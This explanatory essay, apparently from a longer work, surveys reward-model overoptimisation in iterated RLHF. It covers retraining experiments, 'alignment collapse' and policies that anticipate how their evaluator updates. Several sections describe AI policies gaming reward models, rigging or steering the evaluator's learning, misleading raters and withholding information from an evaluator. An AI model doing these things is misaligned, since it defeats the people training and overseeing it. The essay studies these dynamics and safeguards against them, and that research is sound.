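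The Pong agent described earlier, which kept the ball in play without trying to score, had a frozen reward model. Paul Christiano and colleagues concluded from this failure in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* that people need to give feedback throughout training.

A comment on the LessWrong post *on learning to summarize* suggests that the lack of a KL penalty is enough to explain the failure. More tentatively, it adds that larger reward models may generalise better, which would make occasional retraining more workable. The first suggestion is plausible for a chatbot, which can already write well when this training begins. But the Pong agent started from scratch, so a penalty for moving away from its initial policy would also have made the game harder to learn.

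### Four rounds of retraining

Retraining closes the gap at intervals. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi tested how well this works using AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions and simulated raters. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion supplied the labels.

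In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward model picked the better answer in each pair. A new reward model learned from these choices, and a policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. Nearly all configurations ran with eight random seeds.

Overoptimisation decreased from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its start. By the fourth, policies that restarted from the original model in every round kept positive gold scores even beyond that distance. But the improvements got smaller after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained under every design.

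The policies also continued to exploit the reward model between retrainings. An average score can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers, which affect the policy most, so Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the reward model's scores and the gold scores. In every round, the mismatch grew again at large distances, after the policy had moved beyond the range of answers in the latest training data. It grew fastest in the first round.

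#### Keeping old data and averaging old models

Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This may be partly because there was more data, since by the fourth round the pool was four times as large as the latest round's data. Training on a sample from all rounds that was only as large as one round's data worked only slightly better than training on the latest data alone. Gao and colleagues had also found less overoptimisation with more data, although *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they didn't identify an explicit law for it.

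The closest thing to a low-pass filter in these experiments was a reward model that averaged the parameters of all the reward models so far. The latest model makes up half of this average in the second round and a quarter in the fourth, so the average is a moving average whose step size shrinks from 1 to ¼. The averaged model didn't clearly beat the latest model alone. Averaging the models' scores instead of their parameters gave no significant gain either, at least with the smaller reward models.

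If the four models' errors had been independent noise of equal size, averaging the scores would have cut the error variance by three quarters. The models may have shared many of their errors, or the older models may have been so much less accurate that including them cancelled the benefit. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and four rounds is a short test for a filter. With the larger reward models, averaging the scores and using the lowest score from any model both did much better, and both came close to pooling the data by the fourth round.

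#### Policies that had already gone wrong

A better reward model did not always fix a policy that had overoptimised an earlier one. Policies that continued in each round from where the last had ended overoptimised again in the second round, and their mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to entropy falling over so much training, which left the policies' answers too similar for them to find better ones.

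Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result worked better. These policies improved steadily on average, but the runs that had gone furthest wrong still didn't recover. Restarting from the original model was most reliable, although it limits how much a policy can gain over several rounds.

All these results depend on the gold reward model, which applies the same standard however the policy changes. The policy can't mislead it the way RLHF-trained models misled hurried human raters. The experiment shows that retraining helps when the labels stay sound, but it does not test what happens if they get worse as the policy improves at persuasion.

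### The term that standard training leaves out

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, are less optimistic about retraining. They start from the fact that a policy's answers help determine how the next reward model will score that policy, an effect that standard training ignores.

As before, let u be the policy's parameters and w the reward model's. Let J(u, w) be the policy's objective, which is its average score minus a KL penalty, and let w*(u) be the reward model that best fits the answers of policy u. If the reward model retrains fully after each change in the policy, the policy's objective is really J(u, w*(u)). By the chain rule, its gradient is

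∂J/∂u + (∂J/∂w)(dw*/du).

Standard training follows the first term, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second is the *parameter-steering* term, the effect of the policy's answers on its score through retraining. To calculate it, we need to know how the best fit moves. At the best fit, the gradient of the reward model's loss L is zero, and for it to stay zero as u changes, w* must change by

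dw*/du = −(∂²L/∂w²)⁻¹ ∂²L/∂w∂u.

The last factor is how strongly the changed answers pull on the reward model. The other makes the reward model move less if the loss curves steeply, much as strong convexity did for the bank's predictions.

A variant of the length example shows what difference the term can make. An answer of m times the ideal length is again worth m − m²/2, and the policy receives a length penalty of κm²/2, with κ = 0.1. If the reward model's line must give an empty answer zero points, and all the policy's answers have nearly the same length, the best-fitting slope is 1 − m/2.

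Standard training treats the slope w as fixed and settles where w = κm, at m = 1.67. The true quality there is 0.28, out of a maximum of 0.5. The steering term adds −m/2 to the gradient, because longer answers lower the slope later used to score them. With this term, the policy settles at m = 0.91, where the true quality is 0.496.

The loop gain under standard training is −5, so small steps stop the swings, but they leave the settled length at 1.67.

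A policy that takes retraining into account does better in this example because the retrained reward model scores its answers correctly. The policy gains nothing from an overestimate that retraining will remove. This depends on correct labels. If the raters were misled, the same policy would aim for whatever they approved of.

#### Alignment collapse and a proposed correction

Gauthier and colleagues use *alignment collapse* to mean that standard training fails to reach the better outcome that the full gradient would lead to. They describe a loop in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting data reinforces those errors. An appendix gives a slightly different account, in which the reward model may correct an overestimate, but by then the policy has moved on to other answers that the reward model hasn't learned to score. The second account fits their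 experiments more easily, because those experiments use correct labels.

Their remedy, *foresighted policy optimisation*, adds an approximation of the missing term to the policy's objective. When the reward model minimises squared error, the correction for an answer is

−(r − U)‖∇r‖²,

where r is the reward model's score, U is the answer's true value, and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly the score depends on the reward model's parameters. It penalises overrated answers and favours underrated ones. The exact term would require inverting a huge matrix, the ∂²L/∂w² above, so they replace the matrix with the identity. They also use each answer's own gradient instead of an average over all answers.

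In practice, nobody knows U, so their *lookahead* version estimates the correction from how much an answer's score changed between the last two versions of the reward model. If an update has just lowered an answer's score, the reward model had probably overrated that answer.

The theory assumes that the reward model trains almost to convergence between policy updates, which makes it the fast learner. The theory therefore describes the policy's push, but not how a slow reward model would respond.

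#### Simulations in which the reward model is too simple

In the first simulation, the policy chooses a point in 50 dimensions, only three of which are meant to matter. The true value has a sharp peak of 10 at one point, but the reward model is linear and can't represent a peak. Under standard training, the policy increasingly used the other 47 dimensions, and its true value fell over the 300 iterations. With the correction, it ended close to the peak.

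The reward model corrected its score for a given answer much faster than the policy settled, even though its step size was smaller (0.005, against 0.02 for the policy). The size of an update also depends on the data. Near the peak, each update removed about 12 per cent of the reward model's error on the latest answer, while the penalty that holds the policy back acted over about 250 steps.

The second simulation used ten dimensions and a small neural network as the reward model, with two hidden layers of 32 units. The policy took 15 steps for every update of the reward model, which trained on the latest 50 answers. Over 4,000 iterations, the standard policy approached the best answer and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. Results were similar across five random seeds. The correction used the true values in both simulations, so both tested it under favourable conditions.

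The researchers then tried to prevent the collapse without the correction. Enlarging the hidden layers from 32 to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Training the reward model on the last 50 or 500 answers, instead of only the latest one, did not consistently help. But when it trained on every answer since the beginning, the standard policy came close to the best answer even with the small network.

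The policy supplied five new answers per iteration, so the memory of 500 answers covered only the last 100 of the 4,000 iterations. A window like this moves with the policy and eventually drops all of its earlier behavior. A full history keeps the early answers, but it also gives each new batch a smaller share of the data, so a reward model trained on it is a kind of slow evaluator. The experiment doesn't show whether the smaller share or the wider coverage made the difference.

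#### A small test with language models

Gauthier and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open language model. In place of human judgement, they used a frozen copy of the model, rating each answer by the probability the copy gave to the answer's words. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short answers and trained on the one with the highest selection score. They trained only the final layer of the reward model, using the frozen copy's preference between that answer and a reference answer.

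Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction from true preferences, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead correction, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
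| Correction from true preferences, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The version with access to the true preferences clearly beat standard training. The evidence is much weaker for the lookahead version, the only one of the two that developers could use without knowing those preferences. Its one-sided p-value was 0.029, which would be about 0.057 in a two-sided test, and nearly half the comparisons were ties. Its estimates still had the right sign about 93 per cent of the time during training, so the approximation itself seems reasonable in this setting.

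The test also measures alignment collapse only indirectly, because training favoured answers to which the original model assigned high probability, while the final comparison was about truthfulness. The comparisons leave out the model before training, so they don't show whether standard training had made the model worse.

Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the language-model experiment is only a small proof of concept and that their derivation needs a strongly convex loss, which neural reward models generally lack. In their simulation with a neural network, this condition failed at all 81 points they checked. The simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one from the full formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956 (1 would mean the same direction).

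### Why one experiment improved and the other collapsed

Both sets of results come from experiments with labels that stay correct whatever the policy does, so label quality can't explain why they differ. Relying on such labels does limit how far either set applies to human raters, who may approve more wrong answers as the policy becomes more convincing.

Larger networks did better in both cases. The reward models with 160 million parameters consistently beat those with 70 million, and the network with 256 units per layer avoided most of the collapse that occurred in the smaller one. A reward model with more capacity can fit the policy's new answers while losing less accuracy on the old ones.

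The experiments differ most in how much past data the reward model keeps and whether the policy restarts each round. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by pooling all the comparisons and restarting the policy each round. In Gauthier and colleagues' simulation that collapsed, the reward model kept only 50 answers and the policy never restarted. Each study also tested a setup resembling the other's. Wolf and colleagues got their worst results when the policy carried on from the previous round and the reward model trained on a small sample of the data. Gauthier and colleagues' policy did well when the reward model kept everything.

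Restarting the policy also limits how long it can exploit any one set of errors. This may be why even reward models trained only on the latest comparisons improved over the four rounds.

### Updating after every batch

None of these experiments varies only the reward model's update rate. That would mean keeping the policy's training, the labels and the amount of data the same, and measuring the reward model's movement and the gold reward at different step sizes. Recent work on online training, which updates the reward model continually instead of in rounds, comes closer but changes other things too.

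Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with up to 200,000 simulated human choices. They compared three schedules:

- Offline: the initial policy writes all the answers, one reward model learns from the choices between them, and the policy then trains against it.
- Periodic: after every 25,600 choices, a new reward model learns from all the data so far, and the policy trains again from its starting point.
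- Online: both models make small updates after every 64 choices.

The periodic and online schedules both did much better than the offline one for the same number of choices. An online version that also picked the most informative pairs of answers for the raters did best, matching with fewer than 20,000 choices what the offline schedule achieved with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also report that shorter periods improve periodic training. Frequent updating can therefore help a lot when the labels come from a stable source, here a much larger reward model trained on real human choices. But the policy's answers and training changed along with the reward model, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of updating the reward model more often.

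In earlier online methods, performance collapsed after some number of batches. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but gave worse results. The researchers avoided it by adding a small positive number to every reinforcement signal the policy received, which let them keep the higher learning rate. This changes how the policy learns, so the collapse may not have come from a drifting reward model. Still, smaller steps only delayed the failure, while a different update rule prevented it.

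In another method, from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the reward model labels the policy's answers itself. It also estimates the average score that the policy's answers to a question will receive. It treats answers well above this average as good examples and answers well below it as bad ones, and learns to separate the two groups more strongly. Its average accuracy on six standard tests rose from 76.0 to 77.3 per cent. Policies trained with it also improved, with the win rate on one chatbot benchmark rising from 51.7 to 54.2 per cent.

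These results show that self-labelling doesn't have to ruin a reward model. But if the reward model strongly overrates an answer, the method treats that answer as a good example and raises its score further. The six tests use fixed sets of answers, so the reward model could improve on them while its errors grow on the answers that the policy has learned to exploit.

Updating the policy and the evaluator at different speeds is harder when they share parameters. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write programs, choose the better of two programs and repair faulty ones. All three tasks updated the same *adapter*, a small set of added parameters. They trained a second model only to write programs. For both models, the rewards for writing came from running the code, so the policy couldn't corrupt them by changing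 its own judgement.

After five rounds, the model trained with the shared tasks had a KL divergence from the original model of 0.0822, about 34 times the 0.0024 for the model trained without them. It solved more of its training problems over time, but its success rate on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems, fell from 79.6 per cent before training to 77.1 per cent. The other model ended back at 79.6 per cent. That gap is about four problems in a single run, so the difference in divergence is the firmer result. Most of the extra training was also on repairing programs, with only a small weight on judging them.

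In a shorter trial with stronger updates from the extra tasks, the divergence reached 0.094 after three rounds of 200 problems. To limit this drift in the main experiment, the researchers cut the strength of those updates to a fifth and tripled the KL penalty. The divergence was only 0.0003 after the first round but reached 0.096 after six rounds of 311 problems.

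## Policies that anticipate how the slow learner will update

Most of the policies described so far train only on the evaluator's current scores. They may move the evaluator a long way, but their training doesn't reward them for it. The pupils write 20 words more than the marker's normal because that earns the best mark today, and his normal rises as a side effect.

Suppose that some pupils find long essays easier to write than short ones, and realise that the same man will mark their work all year. They start handing in essays 60 words over his normal. These get worse marks than essays 20 words over, but they raise his normal faster, and a higher normal will suit these pupils later. The pupils benefit from the extra length only because it changes how he marks. A policy can learn to push its evaluator in this way if training credits an action with rewards that arrive after the evaluator has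 updated.

### Credit that outlasts the update

If a pupil makes one essay a word longer, the marker's normal is higher by η for the next essay, and the effect then shrinks by a factor of 1 − η with each further essay. Suppose the pupil counts each later essay γ times as much as the one before. The discounted total of these changes is

c = γη / (1 − γ(1 − η)).

A pupil who cares only about today's mark has c = 0, and one who looks ahead without limit has c = 1.

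| Discount factor γ | Rough horizon, 1/(1 − γ) | c at η = 0.01 | c at η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 essay | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 essays | 0.08 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 100 essays | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 essays | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Slowing the marker therefore does weaken this motive, as long as his update time of 1/η essays is long compared with the pupils' horizon.

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result for a learner that waits before reacting. If the learner ignores each action for D rounds, and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an agent with discount factor γ can gain at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) by misleading it. For γ = 0.99, a delay of about 920 rounds brings this bound below 0.01. A moving average protects less well because it starts to respond at once. As a result, c falls only in proportion to η, while the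 bound for a delay falls exponentially with D.

The delay also slows the learner's own progress. The simplest implementation runs D copies of the learner in turn, which can multiply the learner's total losses by D. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce these added losses in several settings by processing the feedback in batches.

The bound limits only how much an agent will give up today to mislead the learner. Pupils who write 20 words more than normal because that earns the best mark give up nothing, so no delay in the learner's updates will stop them.

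### Training that looks further ahead than intended

A designer might try to remove the motive by making the policy *myopic*, which means training it with γ = 0. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how reliable this is in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a learner's data caused by its own behaviour. They call an incentive to cause such a change *hidden* if the change would improve performance but the learner doesn't learn to make it. Altering the training method can *reveal* the incentive.

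In one test, an agent chooses each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. Always cooperating averages 0 points per round, and always defecting averages −½. The researchers trained the agent with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, with γ = 0. They wanted it to defect, because cooperating would show that it was investing in its own future conditions. With ordinary training, it almost never learned to cooperate.

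They then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which trains many copies of the agent in parallel and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same, and each copy still trained with γ = 0. Yet the agents often learned to cooperate when populations were large, especially when the intervals between selections were short. Copies that happened to cooperate created better conditions for themselves, so they scored well and the outer loop made more copies of them.

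The outer loop's longer horizon partly explains the cooperation. With a different outer loop, which maximised total reward over the last T steps, cooperation appeared only if T was greater than 1. But population-based training produced some cooperation even with selection after every step.

Another experiment suggests why a policy with a discount factor of zero (γ = 0) may not behave myopically. An agent using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, had γ = 0 and no outer loop, yet it kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of the five runs shown. The agent tends to repeat itself, so most of its experience of cooperating comes from rounds after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher. Its estimate for cooperating therefore includes benefits that the previous round's choice produced.

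Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing people articles on a topic increases their interest in it, and people who dislike what they see use the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only above 60 per cent accuracy, so weaker learners apparently couldn't exploit their influence on users.

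One countermeasure was to keep moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited another. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well for the recommender.

Reward-model training can have outer loops too. If developers put several policies through several rounds of retraining and keep the one with the highest final score, they may select a policy that has caused its reward model to give higher scores for the same behavior. Krueger and colleagues did not test this case, and their environments were tiny, but their results make it unsafe to infer a policy's effective horizon from its discount factor alone.

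### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn what to aim for while already pursuing it. Their main example is a child who is deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking is the easier goal, with a reward of 10 for succeeding at it, against 1 for medicine. What the child can do to the learning process depends on the parents:

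- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its goal by choosing whom to ask. The process is *riggable*, because the expected result depends on the child's policy.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks. The process is *unriggable*, but the child can still influence it, because the choice of parent matters whenever the two would disagree.
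- If the parents always agree, but the child doesn't know on what, asking reveals a fact that the child can't change. The process is *uninfluenceable*.

In an unriggable process, the expected goal is a martingale under every policy. This means that whatever the child does next, the average of the beliefs it might end up with equals its present belief. The marker's idea of a normal essay length lacks this property because pupils can choose to write essays that are longer than that on average.

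Making a riggable process slower leaves it riggable. Suppose the child starts with a confidence of 0.5 in banking and moves it only a fraction η of the way towards each answer. After n questions to the mother, its confidence is 1 − 0.5(1 − η)ⁿ. After n questions to the father, it is 0.5(1 − η)ⁿ. The difference between them is

1 − (1 − η)ⁿ,

which is above zero for any positive η. With 100 questions the difference is 0.63 at η = 0.01 and 0.10 at η = 0.001, and in the slower case 1,000 questions bring it to 0.63.

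A smaller step size can, however, remove the incentive to rig. At η = 0.01, the first question to the mother raises the child's confidence in banking by 0.005, and so raises the expected reward for becoming a banker by 0.05. If asking carries a penalty of 0.1 and the child collects the reward only once, it won't ask. But if it will collect the reward every year for thirty years, the same question raises its expected total reward by 1.5, so it will ask.

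Armstrong and colleagues tested the original version, in which one parent's answer determines the agent's goal, on a small grid. The agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and each step reduced its reward by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and back before taking the money. Going straight to the money would have earned more reward whichever career was the goal, but only the mother's answer could make the agent certain that its goal was banking.

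When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent asked neither and went for the money. While it had no answer, its goal stayed half banking, which gave it a nominal reward of 4.9. By the standard either parent would have set, it earned −0.1 when it could have earned 0.9. Here the agent gained by withholding information from its evaluator, which it can do however slowly the evaluator learns.

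#### A reversed goal with no average shift

Even a process that no policy can shift on average may be open to manipulation. In Armstrong and colleagues' chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent's goal is for its own colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal but not the colour. The goal is still equally likely to be "white wins" or "black wins", so the process is unriggable. But reversing it lets the agent earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

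Suppose we slow this process down as well. The agent starts with equal weights on white winning and black winning, and the coin moves the weights only a fraction η of the way towards one outcome. A win is then worth η more to the agent than a loss, or η less if the agent reverses the goal. A small η weakens the agent's preference, but the best strategy is still to reverse the goal and lose.

As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what the process *would* have taught under some fixed policy. They compare this to telling an agent to pursue the goal someone would have written in an envelope if the agent had never been switched on. The agent can still write its own message, but that message is no evidence of what the person would have written. They also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Reward models that developers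 retrain on new human judgements seem to fit this description.

### Whether the slower learner leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that slowness can also give a learner an advantage. They study a company whose model, such as a spam filter, faces people who adapt to it. They treat this as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower then makes the best reply. The faster side has time to reply fully before the slower side moves again, so the slower side can choose its moves with that reply in mind. They prove that under certain conditions the slower side reaches the best outcome available to a player who moves first.

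By this reasoning, a slow evaluator should lead its policy, but the result depends on how the slower side learns. In their analysis, a slow company shifts its model slightly in a random direction, waits for people to adapt, measures its loss and uses that measurement to adjust the model. The guarantee requires the loss after people have adapted to be a convex function of the model. Even then, to reduce the average shortfall tenfold, the company needs about 10,000 times as many rounds, each long enough for people to adapt.

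The marker's rule, w ← w + η(x − w), instead reduces the squared gap between the length he considers normal, w, and the length of the essays in front of him, x, as if the pupils would keep writing the same essays. When his normal is 500 words and they write 520, he raises it towards 520.

A marker who learned by trial would set his normal at 510 words for one month and 490 for another. The pupils would write 20 words over it both times, so he would see no benefit in changing it. If he wanted 500-word essays, he would find that a normal of 480 produces them. He can be as slow to update as a marker who only fits his normal to the essays he receives, but he takes the pupils' reaction into account. If an evaluator only fits its data and eventually settles, it does so at one of Perdomo and colleagues' stable points, which need not be the best one.

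Leading can also have bad results. An evaluator whose loss is its prediction error can reduce that loss by inducing the policy to write answers that are easy to score, whether or not they are good.

The leader can also do worse than it would as the follower. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a company predicts an outcome by linear regression, and people can alter their data by up to a fixed amount to raise their predicted outcomes. If that amount is 2 and the true coefficients have length 1, the company's avoidable loss is 0.40 when it leads and 0.25 when it follows. The people gain an average of 0.5 when they lead and 0.4 when they follow, so both sides would prefer a fast model in this case.

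#### A slow average that an opponent can steer

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows how an opponent can exploit a learner that relies on long averages. The paper covers *mean-based* learners, which nearly always choose whichever action would have earned the most in total so far. Several standard algorithms work this way. In the table, which is a version of the paper's example, the opponent chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first.

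| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

An opponent who had to commit to a fixed mixture of rows could average at most 0 per round against a learner who made the best reply. Suppose instead that the two play 1,000 rounds, and the opponent chooses Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest.

During the first half, Left has the highest total, so the learner chooses it and the opponent earns nothing. At half-time the totals are 50 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Left's total drops below zero after 50 more rounds. Middle is now the best reply, but its total takes all 500 remaining rounds to climb back to zero. The learner therefore chooses Right for about 450 rounds, and the opponent earns 2 points in each.

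The learner meets a common standard called *no regret*, because it ends with about 0 points and no single column played throughout would have earned more. However, Middle would have earned about 450 points in the rounds when the learner chose Right. Algorithms with *no swap regret* check each action separately for such missed alternatives. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent facing these algorithms can't average more than it could by committing to a fixed mixture. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions or the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

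Slower averaging gives the opponent more time before the learner adjusts. If the learner keeps an exponential average of each column's payoff, and the opponent switches to Bottom after a long run of Top, the learner chooses Right for about 60 rounds after the switch at η = 0.01 and about 600 at η = 0.001.

Delay protected the learner in Haghtalab and colleagues' analysis because their agents discount the future. Deng and colleagues' opponent counts every round equally, so it can wait for any average to respond, however slow. It treats the learner's totals as a state it can steer, much as the pupils steered the marker using the attainable drifts.

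The opponent needs to know the game. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives an example in which an opponent without that knowledge needs exponentially many rounds, in the number of actions, to discover the best commitment against a mean-based learner. Polynomially many rounds are enough against any learner with no swap regret. The opponent can also do worse when it faces several learners at once. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two no-regret learners in which the opponent gets less than it could by committing against learners who reply perfectly.

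These results show that a slow learner can still be the follower, but they are about players who choose among a few actions, so they apply to reward models only by analogy.

### When foresight corrects and when it rigs

Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy which anticipates retraining corrects itself, while Armstrong and colleagues expect such a policy to push its evaluator towards goals that are easy to satisfy. The outcome depends on what the labels train the evaluator to reward. When the labels are true, a policy that anticipates retraining favours answers that the reward model has underrated.

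If the policy can mislead raters, retraining moves the reward model's score towards their rating rather than the answer's true value. Suppose an answer is worth 2 points, the reward model gives it 4, and the misled raters would give it 8. Retraining on their ratings would raise the score, so a policy that anticipates the update would favour the answer. It would avoid the same answer if the labels were accurate, because retraining would then lower the score.

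In the length example used earlier to explain the parameter-steering term, suppose the raters now give an answer of m times the ideal length an extra credit of km²/2. This changes the reward model's best slope from 1 − m/2 to 1 − (1 − k)m/2. With the length penalty κ at 0.1, a standard policy settles at m = 1/(κ + (1 − k)/2), and one that fully anticipates retraining settles at m = 1/(κ + 1 − k). The two lengths are equal at k = 1, where the effect of foresight changes sign.

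| Raters' extra credit, k | Length, standard policy | Length, with foresight | True quality, standard policy | True quality, with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.86 | 1.67 | −1.2 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | −40 | −40 |
| 1.05 | 13.3 | 20 | −76 | −180 |

Foresight still helps at k = 0.5, even though the raters are already biased, because longer answers lower the slope that the policy will face after retraining. The policy therefore has a reason to keep its answers shorter. Foresight becomes harmful only when the bias is strong enough that longer answers raise the slope. This happens above k = 1, where the policy writes longer answers partly to raise the slope.

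If the reward model is a moving average, the policy's objective includes only the share c of this effect that falls within its horizon. The answer length then settles at m = 1/(κ + (1 + c)(1 − k)/2). For a policy with γ = 0.99, slowing the reward model from η = 0.01 to 0.001 shortens answers from 16.0 to 13.7 when k is 1.05, reducing the rigging. But when the labels are true, the same change lengthens answers from 1.18 to 1.55, because the policy also has less incentive to correct itself.

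## What limits a sustained push and how to detect one

Slow updating limits how far a policy can move its evaluator in a given number of updates. If no essay differs from the marker's normal by more than D words, one update can move that normal by at most ηD words. Suppose it starts at 500 words and nobody can write more than 700. At η = 0.001, each essay raises it by at most 0.2 words, so the pupils need at least 50 essays to raise it by 10. A colleague who compares the marker with the original standard every 50 essays can therefore step in before his normal is more than 10 words too high. At η = 0.01, she would have to check every five essays to keep the same limit.

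This protects the marker only if somebody checks and corrects him, or if scheduled resets correct him without a check. It also requires a limit on D, and it does little for developers who fully retrain a reward model each round, because their η is effectively 1. Other safeguards change a different part of the update, and some can keep the evaluator within a fixed distance of its starting point even when nobody is checking.

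### A pull towards an anchor

An *anchor* is a fixed value, a, towards which the rule keeps pulling the learner back. With a pull of strength λ, the marker's rule becomes

w ← w + η(x − w − λ(w − a)).

His pupils write 20 words more than his normal, so x − w averages 20. His normal rises until the pull toward the anchor cancels this push, which happens 20/λ words above the anchor. With λ = 0.5 and an anchor of a = 500, it settles at 540 words instead of rising to 700. In general, a steady push b moves the learner b/λ from the anchor. The step size η affects only how soon he gets there. He covers 63 per cent of the distance in about 200 essays at η = 0.01 and about 2,000 at η = 0.001.

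Feedback counteracts the anchor. An evaluator with loop gain g has a net restoring strength of 1 − g, which the anchor raises to 1 − g + λ, so the evaluator settles only if λ exceeds g − 1. The pupils' gain is 1, so the marker will settle with any positive λ. The reward model whose raters gave extra credit for length had a gain of 1.2, so it needs a λ above 0.2.

A λ that stops the runaway may still leave the answers far too long. Suppose developers anchor that reward model to a slope of 1/11, where it settled when the labels were accurate. Its rule is then

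w ← w + η(1 + 0.2w − λ(w − 1/11)).

| Strength of the pull, λ | Settled length (ideal = 1) | True quality there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none, keeps growing | – |
| 0.5 | 35 | −572 |
| 2 | 6.6 | −15 |
| 10 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.50 |

At λ = 100, the updates overshoot and grow unless η is below about 0.02, so a strong anchor also needs slow updates.

The anchor resists true corrections as much as false ones. Suppose a new syllabus calls for 600 words, and the marker learns from model essays of that length instead of his pupils' work. With λ = 0.5 he settles at 567 words, two-thirds of the way to 600. With λ = 100 he moves by one word. A pull that strong makes him almost a frozen evaluator, with the drawbacks that Gao and colleagues measured. A KL penalty anchors the policy and leaves the evaluator's rule unchanged.

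### Parameter drift in adaptive control

Control engineers met this problem decades ago in *adaptive control*, where a controller adjusts its own parameters while it runs. Early work aimed at autopilots for aircraft that flew in widely varying conditions (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021, *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*). By the 1970s, engineers had adjustment rules that they could prove stable without outside disturbances. In the 1980s, researchers found that even a bounded disturbance could make the parameters drift without limit.

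For example, a simplified autopilot steers an aircraft back with strength kx when it is a distance x off course, and increases k at the rate γx². In still air, x goes to zero and k stops growing. In a steady crosswind of strength v, the aircraft settles about v/k off course. That distance is never zero, so k keeps growing, roughly as the cube root of time. If γ is ten times smaller, k takes about ten times as long to reach any given value.

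Meanwhile, the aircraft flies closer and closer to its course, so its performance doesn't reveal the problem. *Deadzone-Adapted Disturbance Suppression Control for Strict-Feedback Systems* (2024) reports the same pattern in a simulated system with a persistent disturbance. The controller regulated the output very well while its four adapted parameters grew without bound.

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a delayed problem called *bursting*, in which the parameters drift until the controlled system becomes unstable and its output starts to swing. The swings make the parameters readjust and settle at new values, from which they can drift again.

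Bursting occurs when the data lack *persistent excitation*, meaning they don't keep varying in every direction needed to estimate the parameters. If the variation is large enough compared with the disturbance, the parameters stay bounded. With varied data, engineers can also approximate a slowly adapting controller by its average behaviour, which returns to its resting point after a small displacement. Slow adaptation makes the approximation accurate, but the variation in the data causes the return. By analogy, an evaluator is more exposed to drift when its policy's outputs have become nearly alike.

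In 1984, Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic proposed a remedy that doesn't depend on varied data. Their *σ-modification*, or *leakage*, adds a term that continually pulls each parameter back towards zero. For the autopilot, k then grows at the rate γ(x² − σk) and settles near the cube root of v²/σ, whatever the value of γ. *Regret Analysis* (2025) notes that the same term appears when a learner minimises a loss plus a penalty on the squared size of its parameters, as is common in machine learning.

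*Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) describes the drawback. The system can settle away from its target even when nothing disturbs it, and the designer can't know how far away, because that depends on the true parameter, which is unknown. The marker who stopped at 567 words also settled away from the target without being able to know by how much.

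Engineers have several ways to reduce this cost:

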